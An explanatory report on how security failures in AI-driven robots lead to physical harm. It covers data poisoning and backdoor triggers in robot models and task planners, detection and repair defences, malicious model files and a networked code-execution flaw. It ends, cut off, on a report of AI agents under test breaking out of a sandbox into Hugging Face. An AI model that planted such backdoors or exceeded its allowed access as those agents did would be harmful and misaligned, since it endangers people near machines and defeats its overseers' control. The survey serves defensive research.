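# How security failures in AI development lead to wrong decisions and physical harm

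## From a security weakness to an injury

A security failure in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a weakness in how people built, tested, connected or updated it that lets someone else misuse or alter it. In a chatbot, the damage is mostly to information, such as a false answer or a leaked record. But AI models now also steer robots and vehicles and advise the people who run industrial plants and treat patients. In these settings, the same kind of weakness can cause a crushed foot or a wrong dose. Understanding how this happens requires knowing how such a machine works from moment to moment and how many people handle its model before the machine moves anything.

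### Sense, decide, act

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a robot works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, and a model uses the measurements to select an action. A controller turns the action into commands, and actuators (motors, grippers, brakes) carry them out. Sensors then measure the result, and the model uses the new measurements to select the next action. Depending on the robot, the model may be a task planner, which turns a goal into a list of steps, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

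Errors can grow when an AI system acts in a loop rather than giving a single answer. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that a minor perception error can grow as it passes through planning and control, and that a robot's parts seldom pass on how uncertain their estimates are. The robot then continues at full speed on a poor estimate when it should slow down and check again. A serious failure may therefore occur even if no single part is broken. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *From bits to atoms* that momentum and force can enlarge an error before anything corrects it.

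Running a robot is also separate from training it. New measurements change a running robot's estimate of where things are, but they need not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Gao and colleagues point out that new weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not by itself put them on any robot. Someone would have to pass or bypass these steps to change the weights a robot uses, but not to change what its camera picks up.

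### Who handles the model

Between the first recorded example and a robot on a warehouse floor lie eight stages, usually with different companies in charge.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | People and robots record images, instructions and movements; annotators label them | Model developer and its data suppliers |
| Training | The developer sets the model's weights from the data | Model developer |
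| Fine-tuning | A company trains the model further on examples from its own machines | Robot maker or a contractor |
| Packaging | Engineers bundle weights, code libraries and settings into files a robot can load | Model developer and robot maker |
| Testing | Testers run the system in simulation and on real machines | Robot maker, sometimes an outside laboratory |
| Integration | A specialist firm fits the robot to a site: network, speed limits, protective zones | Integrator |
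| Operation | Staff work beside the robot and manage its accounts and maintenance | Operating company |
| Updates | The supplier sends new weights or software, and the site installs them | Supplier and operating company |

Contracts can divide the work differently. In 2018 ISO, the international standards organisation, issued guidance on machine makers' security duties, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) reprints. According to that guidance, no party may pass its responsibility for security to another, yet no party has all the information it would need to act alone. For example, the manufacturer should build in a way to upgrade the software, while the user has to install the upgrades. The guidance lists component suppliers, manufacturers, integrators and users, but has no separate category for the firm that collected the training data, which reflects the guidance's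 age.

### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage, whatever the cause. This definition goes back to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to addressing safety in international standards. Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, as Zhao explains in *此安全非彼安全* (2026), an appeal to Chinese engineers to stop using a single word for safety and security. Security is protection against people or programs that deliberately misuse or alter a system. According to Netkachova and Bloomfield's *Security-Informed Safety* (2016), safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment.

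Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, prefer to distinguish the two fields by intent, so that AI safety covers unintended harm and AI security covers attacks. This is a convenient way to divide up research, but it is hard to apply to accidents. Lin and colleagues themselves describe a car crash caused by a hijacker as both a security breach and a safety failure. Feng and colleagues observe that the same wrong detection can come from a laser that someone aims at a sensor or from an unlucky reflection, so people in the vehicle's path need protection from both.

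### Why planning for accidents is not enough

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a moving machine arm within reach of a person. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Where the risk is too high, they redesign the machine or add a safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, meant to prevent harm when something else fails.

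For machinery, the parent standard is ISO 12100, which limits the safety assessment to a machine's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam. The ISO guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint explicitly excludes attacks through a machine's computers, because sabotage is a crime and falls outside safety legislation, but it advises manufacturers to consider such attacks after completing the safety assessment. The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010, and Intertek's *Bringing Safety Thinking into the Digital Age* (2025), a testing company's commentary, notes that it was not written with AI, cybersecurity or remote updates in mind. Its replacement was still a draft in July 2026, open for public comment until 14 September, according to *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards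 institute, DIN.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, goes somewhat further. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses, which require hazard analysis to consider "malevolent or unauthorised action". Where such action is foreseeable, the standard recommends but does not require an analysis of security threats, and its scope excludes requirements for security measures.

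The same chapter uses a chemical reactor to show how an intruder can invalidate a safety analysis. The intruder can create the hazard directly by letting in too much of the reacting material. The intruder can also make a known hazard more frequent. If engineers expected the reactor to overheat once a year and it now overheats daily, the vessel wears out in a way their analysis did not account for. Finally, the intruder can disable the safety function, for instance by blocking the temperature signal that should shut off the inflow.

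Deliberate attacks undermine estimates of how likely harm is, as two safety engineers pointed out on a professional mailing list. Bishop (2015), in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, wrote that the likelihood of random events is fairly constant, while that of deliberate ones varies and is hard to quantify, and that new forms of attack keep appearing even when the system has not changed. Thomas (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, asked what happens to a safety argument if the chance of catastrophe depends mostly on how much someone wants to cause it.

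Suppose that a robot's control software fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands (event A), and that a separate emergency stop also fails once in 1,000 (event B). The chance that both fail together is P(A) × P(B given A). If the failures are independent, this is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose that one stolen password gives an intruder control of both systems. The intruder can then raise P(B given A) to nearly 1 at will, and the emergency stop adds almost no protection. P(A) also depends on what the intruder does, not just on the equipment. Netkachova and Bloomfield list this loss of independence among the main ways security affects a safety argument.

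A check that catches accidental errors may be useless against deliberate tampering. Lin and colleagues give the example of a checksum, a short number, S = CRC(m), that a sender computes from a message and the receiver computes again on arrival. If noise on the line has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But an adversary who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), prevents this because nobody can compute it without the secret key k. A robot that tests software updates only by their checksums will accept a malicious update if the attacker has recomputed the checksum.

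An attacker can also choose when to act, waiting for a ‌moment when the system is vulnerable or creating one, whereas random faults are not timed to do harm. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated chemical plant based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark in chemical engineering. The team combined an attacker's possible steps, the plant's possible faults and the prescribed responses to those faults in one model, then used a planning program to search for a route to a critical failure. No route existed with the attacks and faults alone, but the program found one when the responses were included. In that route, an attack causes a fault, the response to the fault opens a new way into the network, and a second attack through that opening causes the critical failure. Responses that can create such an opening include switching on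 a maintenance mode or a diagnostic connection. The team confirmed every step on a test bench of virtual machines. Because the attacker starts with access to the office network and the plant exists only in software, the result shows that such routes are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

An attacker can exploit even a safety function that works perfectly. Many trains and power plants stop when something goes wrong, and Netkachova and Bloomfield note that this makes it fairly easy to put them out of service.

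The idea that an insecure system cannot be called safe comes from Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud's 2013 workshop paper, *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*. They revised the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe) for devices such as infusion pumps to account for attackers. They observed that the hazards stay the same, but engineers may change their judgement of how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident once they stop assuming a "benevolent threat model".

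Britain's National Protective Security Authority has since adopted the slogan in its official guidance, *Security-informed safety* (2023). The slogan means that a security problem can defeat a safety argument. Zhao warns against reading it as a claim that safety and security are the same thing.

### Six links

A security weakness can lead to an injury in six steps. A weak security practice gives an attacker access, which the attacker uses to corrupt training data, a model, an input or a command. The system then makes a wrong decision, and a machine or a person acts on it. The safety functions fail to stop the action, and someone is hurt.

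Suppose a warehouse uses wheeled robots to carry crates along aisles where people also walk. The manufacturer distributes new versions of the robots' AI model from an update server. Several contractors share one account on that server, and nobody changed the password when one of them left. The robots install any file whose checksum matches. An outsider who has obtained the password logs in to the server.

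The outsider replaces the model file with an altered one and computes a new checksum. The small alteration raises the confidence the software needs to count a shape as a person. (Zhao uses a similar tampered perception threshold to show how a security threat invalidates the safety case of an automated vehicle.) The robot behaves as before in an empty aisle or when a person is standing in plain view, so a short test drive would not reveal the change.

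Some days later, a worker crouches at a low shelf, half hidden by a pallet. The original model would have detected a person, but the altered one wrongly classifies the aisle as clear. The controller, working as designed, responds to that output by setting a speed of two metres per second.

The one remaining safety function is a laser scanner at the front, independent of the model, which should brake the robot when anything enters a protective zone ahead of it. But the integrator stored the size of that zone in a settings file that updates can overwrite, and the outsider's update has shortened it from two metres to half a metre. At two metres per second, the robot covers half a metre in a quarter of a second. Its brakes need longer than that to stop it, so it hits the worker and breaks an ankle.

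The outsider may not have meant to injure anyone. The ISO guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint grades motives by their relevance to machine safety. It rates the theft of know-how as irrelevant, a wish to cause economic damage as "unlikely but possible" to affect safety, and an attack on infrastructure or people, such as terrorism, as likely to affect it. It also notes that access alone can have unintended consequences. Someone who only meant to disrupt deliveries could have caused the same injury.

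Several people could have prevented the injury. The maker could have closed the shared account, or had the robots accept only updates signed with a secret key. The operating company could have tested the new version on one robot, using partly hidden dummies, before installing it on the rest. The integrator could have prevented updates from changing the scanner's settings. This last measure supports an objection to the slogan about security and safety. A blog at Imperial College London notes that some would argue an insecure component can be part of a safe system if the system constrains its effect. That is true in the warehouse, provided the constraint is itself secure. If updates had been unable to change the scanner's settings, the tampered model would have caused a sudden stop and no injury.

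The links can take other forms. To get access, an attacker may only need to walk into the building and put up a misleading sign in view of the robot's camera. A person may be the one who acts on the decision, as when a nurse sets a pump to the dose a model recommends.

### Three kinds of failure

If investigators know only that the robot drove into a worker, they cannot yet tell what an attacker did or what to repair, because three different kinds of failure look the same to a bystander. Feng and colleagues trace one example of each kind through a robot's hardware and software.

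Some attacks leave the model intact and manipulate its input. In one example, an attacker fires a laser pulse into a vehicle's sensor, which makes a nonexistent obstacle appear in the data, and the vehicle brakes hard. These attacks include adversarial inputs, which are images, objects or texts made to cause a wrong output from a normally trained model. They also include prompt injection, in which the model treats text or speech from its surroundings as an instruction. Ma and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, a user's prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, also leaves the weights unchanged.

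In another case the model itself is corrupt. Someone slips an altered recording of a robot's movements into the training data (data poisoning), and training builds a backdoor into the weights, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The robot can cause harm long afterwards and far away, when it encounters the signal. The warehouse robot's model was also corrupt, but the outsider tampered with it after training, and the tampering took effect without a special signal.

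A forged command can also override a correct decision by the model. Feng and colleagues describe an unauthorised program that joins the network connecting a robot's parts and sends the motors a false speed. The model may have output "stop" a moment earlier, in which case the security failure causes harm without the system making a wrong decision.

These examples are illustrations and may not cover every case. The kinds also overlap, since a backdoor does nothing until the right input arrives. Still, the distinction helps investigators decide where to look. If the robot's log shows that the motors received a different command from the one the model issued, somebody forged it or altered it on the way, and retraining the model would not fix the problem. If the commands match, the next step is to compare the weights on the robot with the developer's own copy. A difference suggests tampering after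 release. Matching weights are consistent with a false input to a sound model, but also with poisoning before release, which would leave the same backdoor in the developer's copy.

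## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers in robot models

When an attacker poisons a robot's model before its release, the tampering lies in the recordings from which the model learned to move.

### Learning by imitation

Vision-language-action models typically learn by copying people. An operator guides an arm through a task while a computer records the camera images, written instruction, joint positions and motor commands. Engineers call each recording a demonstration. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026), an operator recorded 400 demonstrations, each 15 seconds long, of picking up a Lego brick and putting it on a black square.

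Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the action the operator took in each recorded scene. This procedure, called behaviour cloning, does not check whether the action made sense. Kalra (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, found that simple edits to the demonstrations can therefore plant a backdoor, even if the attacker cannot see inside the model. The attacker adds a trigger to a few demonstrations and replaces their recorded actions with different ones. The trigger, which later sets off the hidden behaviour, could be an object on the table or an odd word in the instruction.

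In *AttackVLA* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues write the objective of training on such data as the sum of two losses:

L = L(clean) + L(poisoned)

Each loss is the average of −log p(a | x), where x is the image and instruction, a is the recorded action, and p(a | x) is the probability the model assigns to a given x. L(clean) is averaged over the N untouched demonstrations, and L(poisoned) is averaged over the M altered ones. The poisoning rate is M/(N+M).

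Suppose an attacker has altered 40 of a company's 1,000 demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 4%. Partway through training, the model might give the recorded action a probability of 0.8 in a clean demonstration but only 0.01 in an altered one, because the altered actions contradict the rest of the data. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.22 for the clean demonstration and 4.61 for the altered one. If the training program draws demonstrations at random, the clean ones contribute 0.96 × 0.22 = 0.21 to the average loss and the altered ones 0.04 × 4.61 = 0.18. The altered 4% of the data therefore accounts for 46% of the loss, and training can remove that share by tying the altered actions to the trigger. With only 10 altered demonstrations, the share drops to 17%, which is one reason low poisoning rates make attacks harder. The same arithmetic applies to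 other models that learn from examples, including those that advise doctors.

### Why acceptance tests pass

A buyer normally tests a robot on ordinary jobs in ordinary surroundings. L(clean) is the loss under those conditions, and training has kept it low, so the poisoned model behaves like a sound one unless a tester happens to produce the trigger.

Bühler and Schutera tested this on a real robot arm by adding three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones, just under 1% of the total, with a made-up word as the trigger. Without the word, the poisoned model placed the brick in about half of its attempts, the same as an unpoisoned model. With the word in the instruction, it failed all 90 attempts and moved the arm to a fixed position. In training, the word came at the start of the instruction, but it worked equally well in the middle or at the end.

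A single poisoned demonstration cut the success rate to 6.7% when the trigger word was present. However, the unfamiliar word also lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate, to 27.8%, so the effect of that demonstration should be measured from 27.8%, not 50%. The team tested one task, one small model and one trigger word.

### Spoiling a task

Most published backdoors aim only to make a robot fail, which takes less precision than making it perform a different action. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the starting position of the robot arm's joints as the trigger. They searched for a small shift from the normal starting position that was still distinctive enough for the model to learn. They ran the search on a stand-in model, so an attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the victim's model.

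Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the demonstrations by reversing every recorded movement in them. Random movements had worked less well, probably because they gave the model no consistent pattern to learn. In tests on a low-cost, 3D-printed arm, with five models and five tasks such as opening a drawer, the trigger, which was the arm's starting position, caused between 89.5% and 98.3% of attempts to fail. Two earlier backdoors with visible triggers caused between 36% and 76% to fail on the same tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to lighting and viewpoint, which affect how an object looks but not the arm's joint angles. In simulation, where images vary less, the starting position had no clear advantage over visible triggers.

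Counting every failed job as a successful attack can overstate how well the attack works, because robots also fail without being attacked. Guo and colleagues' unpoisoned models failed up to a fifth of their jobs on the real arm, and two of them failed about half of the longest tasks in simulation.

### Imposing a chosen movement

Making a robot carry out a movement the attacker has chosen is harder because the attacker has to keep control for longer. Each action changes the next camera image, so the poisoned model must keep following the attacker's chosen movement while the robot approaches an object, grasps it, lifts it, carries it and puts it down.

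Li and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind, BackdoorVLA, with a 4% poisoning rate and a trigger that combined an object in view with a phrase in the instruction. They tested it on three models in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The models carried out the attacker's whole sequence in 58.4% of trials on average, ranging from 100% for one model on one group of tasks to 10% for another model on a different group. The phrase alone worked in 66.7% of trials, so adding the object did not help. An earlier backdoor that only had to make the robot fail its task succeeded in nearly 100% of trials on the same models.

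On a real Franka arm, a common research robot, BackdoorVLA imposed the attacker's chosen sequence of movements in 50% of trials. With no trigger, the same poisoned models completed their intended task 60% of the time. An attack that only makes the arm open its gripper succeeded just 20% of the time on that arm, so imposing chosen movements does not always have a lower success rate than a simpler attack.

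In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues made a robot arm perform a chosen movement with 1% of the training data poisoned, a lower rate than in earlier attacks. At that rate, ordinary training on a mix of clean and poisoned data mostly fails to teach the backdoor. BackdoorVLA and a similar attack got the arm to approach the trigger object almost every time, but lost control of the arm while it was carrying the object or putting it down. Huang and colleagues found that one cause was a conflict during training. In 68% of their measurements, the adjustment that would reduce error on clean data worked against the one that would teach the backdoor.

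To work around this, they first adjusted the texture, size and position of the trigger object to increase its influence on the model. Then they trained two sets of add-on weights, one on clean demonstrations and one on poisoned ones, and merged both into the model. Across four models in simulation, the robot completed the attacker's chosen movement in 78.2% of trials, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method.

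This result applies to an attacker who controls the training. Someone who can only slip files into a dataset could not carry out both steps. One of the team's comparisons does suggest that the trigger matters most. With conventional add-on weights, the adjusted trigger still reached 68.8% on one group of tasks, while the unadjusted trigger reached only 20.4% even with the improved training.

Huang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. In 80 trials with the trigger object on the table, the arm completed the attacker's movement 46 times, its assigned task eight times, and neither 26 times.

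| Experiment on a real arm | Poisoning rate | Job spoiled when trigger present | Chosen movement completed | Normal success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 0.9% | 100% | Not counted separately | About 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% | 89.5–98.3% | Not attempted | 78.6–97.1% |
| Li and colleagues, BackdoorVLA | 4% | Not reported | 50% | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | 90% | 57.5% | 60% |

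An attack that only makes the robot fail its task may be just as dangerous to someone standing near the arm as one that makes it perform a movement the attacker chose. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops the knife it is holding. Choosing the movement also lets the attacker decide what gets damaged. None of these experiments measured force or took place near a person, so the percentages are rates of misbehaviour, not injury.

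### Backdoors with an off switch

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, another paper from November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy trained a small model to misbehave when the robot arm started in a certain position and the instruction contained a certain code. A second code in the instruction restored normal behaviour, even though the arm's position had not changed. One version also required a faint pattern in the camera image. Such a switch could hide the backdoor from an investigator, who might recreate the scene of an accident exactly and see the robot work properly.

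The evidence for this attack is weaker than for the others. Syeda and Elmahallawy altered 20% of the demonstrations, a large share. They tested mostly on single frames from recorded data and counted a success when the model's first predicted action came close to the attacker's target. By that measure, the two switchable versions succeeded in 63–71% of cases without the second code and in none with it. The success rate fell to 24–50% with a larger model in simulation. The team scripted the movements in the physical demonstration by hand, so no poisoned model has yet shown this behaviour on a real arm.

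A standard test for unusual actions flagged the switchable backdoors in only 1–18% of cases, compared with 96–98% for State Backdoor. Two other tests caught the switchable backdoors on the recorded data. One repeats an input and checks whether the bad action returns, and the other compares the overall pattern of actions with normal behaviour. Both work only if the defender has already found an input that contains the trigger.

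### A corrupted task planner

In robots that use a task planner, attackers can target a component smaller than the whole model. Several robots may share one large language model on a central server. The company leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a soft prompt for each robot. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before each instruction to steer the shared model towards that robot's work.

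Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues put a backdoor in the soft prompt alone (*MuTRAP*, 2025, accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026). They trained the prompt on 5,000 examples of household tasks and added poisoned copies of a tenth of those examples for each of two trigger words. The shared model had no backdoor, so inspecting the server would have found nothing wrong.

The team repeated this with seven openly available language models. With a trigger word in the instruction, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps the attacker wanted. Without one, their plans were free of such steps at least 99.4% of the time, and in a simulated home they completed about as many ordinary tasks as before the attack. The rates with a trigger are far higher than those for imposed movements, but the job is also much easier, because a planner only has to write a few lines of text,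 while a vision-language-action model has to keep the arm on course from start to finish.

The physical demonstration used an arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. The robot received an instruction to serve an apple, followed by a trigger word. It put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand, which was the last step of its plan. The team reported no success rate for the physical robot, but the demonstration shows that it had no check between plan and movement to block such a step.

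MuTRAP also shows how an attacker who chooses triggers carelessly might be caught. With ten planted triggers taken from earlier papers or picked at random, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which a tester would soon notice. Choosing the triggers with an optimisation program reduced that to 2.5%.

### Who could do this

An attacker needs a chance to get the altered data into training and another to present the trigger to the working robot. The papers often assume the attacker has one or both.

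Shared datasets are the most open route for poisoning. LeRobot, an open-source robotics project, collects demonstrations from volunteers, with no guarantee that all of them are honest. Its community collection held 481 datasets and about 22,900 demonstrations, according to figures that Bühler and Schutera cite from the project's paper. To reach a 1% poisoning rate, as in their experiment, an attacker would have to contribute about 230 poisoned demonstrations. The attacker would not need a robot, because they can edit existing recordings. The missing controls are vetting of contributions and a verifiable record of provenance, meaning where each demonstration came from and who changed it.

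Whether 230 is the right number depends on whether the number of poisoned demonstrations matters more than their share of the training data, which Bühler and Schutera leave open. They cite research on language models that found about 250 poisoned samples could corrupt models of very different sizes. If robot models follow the same pattern, the number matters more, and a handful of poisoned demonstrations might be enough even in a huge collection. If the share matters, large collections offer some protection.

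Outsourced fine-tuning gives an attacker more power. A contractor who trains the model can do everything that Huang and colleagues did, and can also plant a backdoor in a soft prompt. The customer receives finished weights and perhaps some test results. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that users deploy these models through pipelines they cannot audit. The strongest attacks all become practical with outsourcing, so a dishonest or compromised contractor is a more serious threat than an anonymous volunteer, though easier to identify afterwards if someone kept records.

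Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician triggering the backdoor by setting the arm's starting position during routine calibration. The technician would also need access to the training data, or an accomplice who had it. Someone with that much access could do damage more simply with ordinary tools. The main advantage of the backdoor would be that it leaves little evidence beyond a slightly unusual starting position.

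In many workplaces, an attacker would have difficulty presenting the trigger. A stranger cannot easily add a word to a factory robot's instructions, though a visitor might leave an object in view of its camera. An attacker could choose a common word or object and wait for someone to present it by accident, but the buyer's testers might then present it too. An attacker who can replace the finished model file, as in the warehouse example, avoids both problems. All the attacks in these papers took place in simulations or laboratories.

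### Checking the data

If each demonstration carries a signed record of its provenance, including who made it and every later change, a developer can refuse data from unknown sources before training starts. After an incident, the developer can find everything a suspect contributor supplied, remove it and train again. Bühler and Schutera want robotics projects to treat provenance as a priority, but neither they nor the other teams measured how much it would help. A signature also can't show whether the contributor it identifies is honest.

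Someone therefore still has to look at the data, and robot datasets are small enough to make that realistic. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 demonstrations take just over four hours to watch, and the whole LeRobot community collection takes about 95 hours. The poisoned demonstrations in Bühler and Schutera's experiment consisted of one still image repeated for 15 seconds, which a simple program could find. Comparing the recorded commands with the joint positions that follow them might reveal the reversed movements in State Backdoor, unless the attacker had altered both. A complete and natural-looking demonstration of the wrong task would be harder to spot, because the only sign is that it doesn't match the instruction. It is not yet known how few poisoned demonstrations an auditor can reliably detect.

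Removing a backdoor after training has proved difficult. Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned model for another 5,000 steps using clean data alone, and the attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%. The model's normal performance also dropped by five percentage points. Guo and colleagues tried to stop State Backdoor by pruning the network, which deletes parts that may hold the backdoor, and by compressing the camera images. Neither worked, and compression could hardly have helped because the trigger is not in the image.

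Li and colleagues tried several defences against BackdoorVLA, all of which alter or screen the input. Adding noise to the images or slightly scrambling the instructions made no difference. Using a language model to screen instructions for suspicious phrases reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 55%. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction reduced it to zero, but also stopped the robot from completing any normal task.

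### Detecting a trigger at work

Defences that monitor the model's internal signals have done better. *TrustVLA* learns from a few clean runs what those signals normally look like. When they become abnormal, it searches for a small area of the camera image that brings them back to normal when covered. It then paints over that area and lets the robot continue. In simulation, this cut the success rate of one image-based backdoor from 100% to an average of 7%, while normal performance changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, earlier defence built by several of the same researchers.

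Fu and colleagues claim only that their defence works against triggers that occupy a compact part of the image, and they do not promise recovery against an attacker who designs a trigger to evade it. Because the defence paints over part of the image, it cannot remove a word from an instruction or correct a joint angle.

The detector in *TMT*, from October 2026, makes fewer assumptions about what the trigger looks like. It learns how the model represents normal inputs and how that representation changes from one layer of the network to the next, and it raises an alarm when either looks wrong. After learning from three simulated tasks, it faced three backdoors on tasks it had not seen:

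| Effect of the backdoor | Triggered runs detected | False alarms on normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails its task | 100% | 0.6% |
| Robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| Gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% |

It also caught every triggered run on a real arm, with no false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 1,000 jobs a day would stop 86 times for no reason. An alarm at any point in a run counts as a detection, so some alarms may come too late to prevent harm. The detector also selects which layers to monitor after catching a triggered run on a familiar task, so its results on new tasks depend on the attacker having already tried once.

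*TMT* also includes a way to repair the model. A copy of the poisoned model learns to respond to scenes with the trigger as the original responds to the same scenes without it. This raised success on triggered tasks to between 92.2% and 95.5%, but the defender must already know the trigger to create the paired scenes.

### Checking the plan

A defender who cannot find the backdoor can still check the actions the model proposes. *PROTEA* (2026), by Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues from the group behind MuTRAP, describes a checker for task planners that uses a separate language model as a judge. The checker first discards objects irrelevant to the plan. It then gives the judge one action at a time, along with the current state of the room and the actions so far. If the judge approves the action, the checker updates its description of the room and moves on to the next one; otherwise, the robot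 stops.

The step-by-step record is meant to catch harm that isn't visible in any single action. For example, pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup to a table and serving coffee in it may each look innocent when other steps come between them.

To test the checker, the team inserted dangerous behaviour into 750 harmless household plans, sometimes scattering it among ordinary steps. They compared six judges, first giving each one the whole plan at once. Every judge had a precision of at least 90%, meaning that at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful. The judges differed much more in recall, the share of harmful plans they caught. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% and GPT-4o-mini 94%, but Phi-4 caught only 50.7%.

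Checking plans step by step helped the weaker judges find scattered harm but made the stronger ones overcautious. They objected when a robot walked towards a bin or threw away clean towels. Grok-3-mini's precision fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, so almost a third of the plans it flagged were harmless, and its recall did not improve. False alarms would make up an even larger share of the flagged plans in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may do better.

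PROTEA depends on a judge that the attacker has not corrupted and on an accurate description of the room. If the robot's cameras misidentify bleach as water, the judge will approve coffee made with bleach. PROTEA's developers also inserted the harmful steps used in its tests themselves and did not test it on MuTRAP's poisoned planners. Those planners' instructions to pick up a knife and cut a hand should be among the easier cases to catch, since the dangerous steps are consecutive.

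A vision-language-action model does not write a plan that a checker could read, so a check on its output has to be based on the speed and force of the robot's movement and its distance from people.

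## Model files, code libraries and test environments

Robot makers rely on software that other people wrote. A harmful file in that software can change the model, or the commands the robot receives, even if none of the training demonstrations were poisoned.

### What a robot maker downloads

A company building a robot arm to pack boxes might download the weights of a general vision-language-action model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and fine-tune them with a library such as LeRobot. The library depends on PyTorch, which does the arithmetic of training, and on many smaller packages. An installer fetches these automatically from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The company might run the training on rented cloud computers. A build server would then bundle the weights, libraries and settings into a container image, a package of software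 ready to run, for the robots to download.

At almost every step, a computer requests something by name and accepts what it receives. An attacker can invent a name that looks official, take over the account behind a real name, or change what a server returns for that name.

CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that a repository posing as an official OpenAI project reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. It offered a tool for removing private information from datasets before training, but delivered a program that steals passwords and keys. The security firm HiddenLayer estimated that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran it in some 36 hours, though download counts can include automated traffic. A robot developer who ran it could have exposed the password to their company's update server, and the outsider in the warehouse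 example got in with such a password.

### Files that run code

The file that holds a model's weights may also contain instructions that run code. For years, PyTorch users saved models with pickle, Python's standard method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of them tell Python to call a function named in the file. Normally the function does something harmless, such as creating an empty array, but an attacker can name one that runs a system command. The command runs while the file loads, before anyone has tested the model, and with all the permissions of the person who opened it.

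Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors. Each file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every array, and the rest of the file contains the arrays' numbers. An array of 1,000 by 1,000 weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000,000 bytes, which the loading program only has to copy into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function.

PyTorch instead added a restricted mode that lets pickle files call only functions on an approved list, and made it the default in January 2025. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could bypass the restriction in earlier versions, which suggests that leaving code out of a file format is safer than restricting what the code can do.

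The safetensors format protects the computer that loads a model file, but it doesn't protect people near a robot controlled by a backdoored model. The backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the file, so the model loads normally. Many models also come with separate Python code that defines the network, and a user who agrees to run that code loses the protection safetensors provides.

### The LeRobot flaw

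Large models often need more computing power than a robot can carry. LeRobot therefore lets a robot send its camera images and joint positions over a network to a more powerful computer, called the policy server, which runs the model and sends back the next movements.

In April 2026 security researchers disclosed a critical flaw in this arrangement, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The programs at both ends unpacked incoming data with pickle without checking who had sent it, and the connection had no encryption. Anyone who could reach one of these programs over the network could run their own code on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 0.5.1 as affected. There was no patch on 28 April, according to OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote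 Code Execution* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents and hazards.

LeRobot used an unsafe format for its messages, but an engineer who inspected the model file would have found nothing wrong, because LeRobot saves its model weights as safetensors.

The OECD entry includes physical safety among the risks. An intruder on the policy server could send the arm false movement commands, and an intruder on the robot's own computer could bypass the model. Neither would need to tamper with the model itself. The severity score rates the danger to computers, but the danger to a person also depends on what the arm can reach and whether an independent safety function limits its speed and force.

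### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by running programs themselves. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in turning software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, an internal package store that fetched packages for them.

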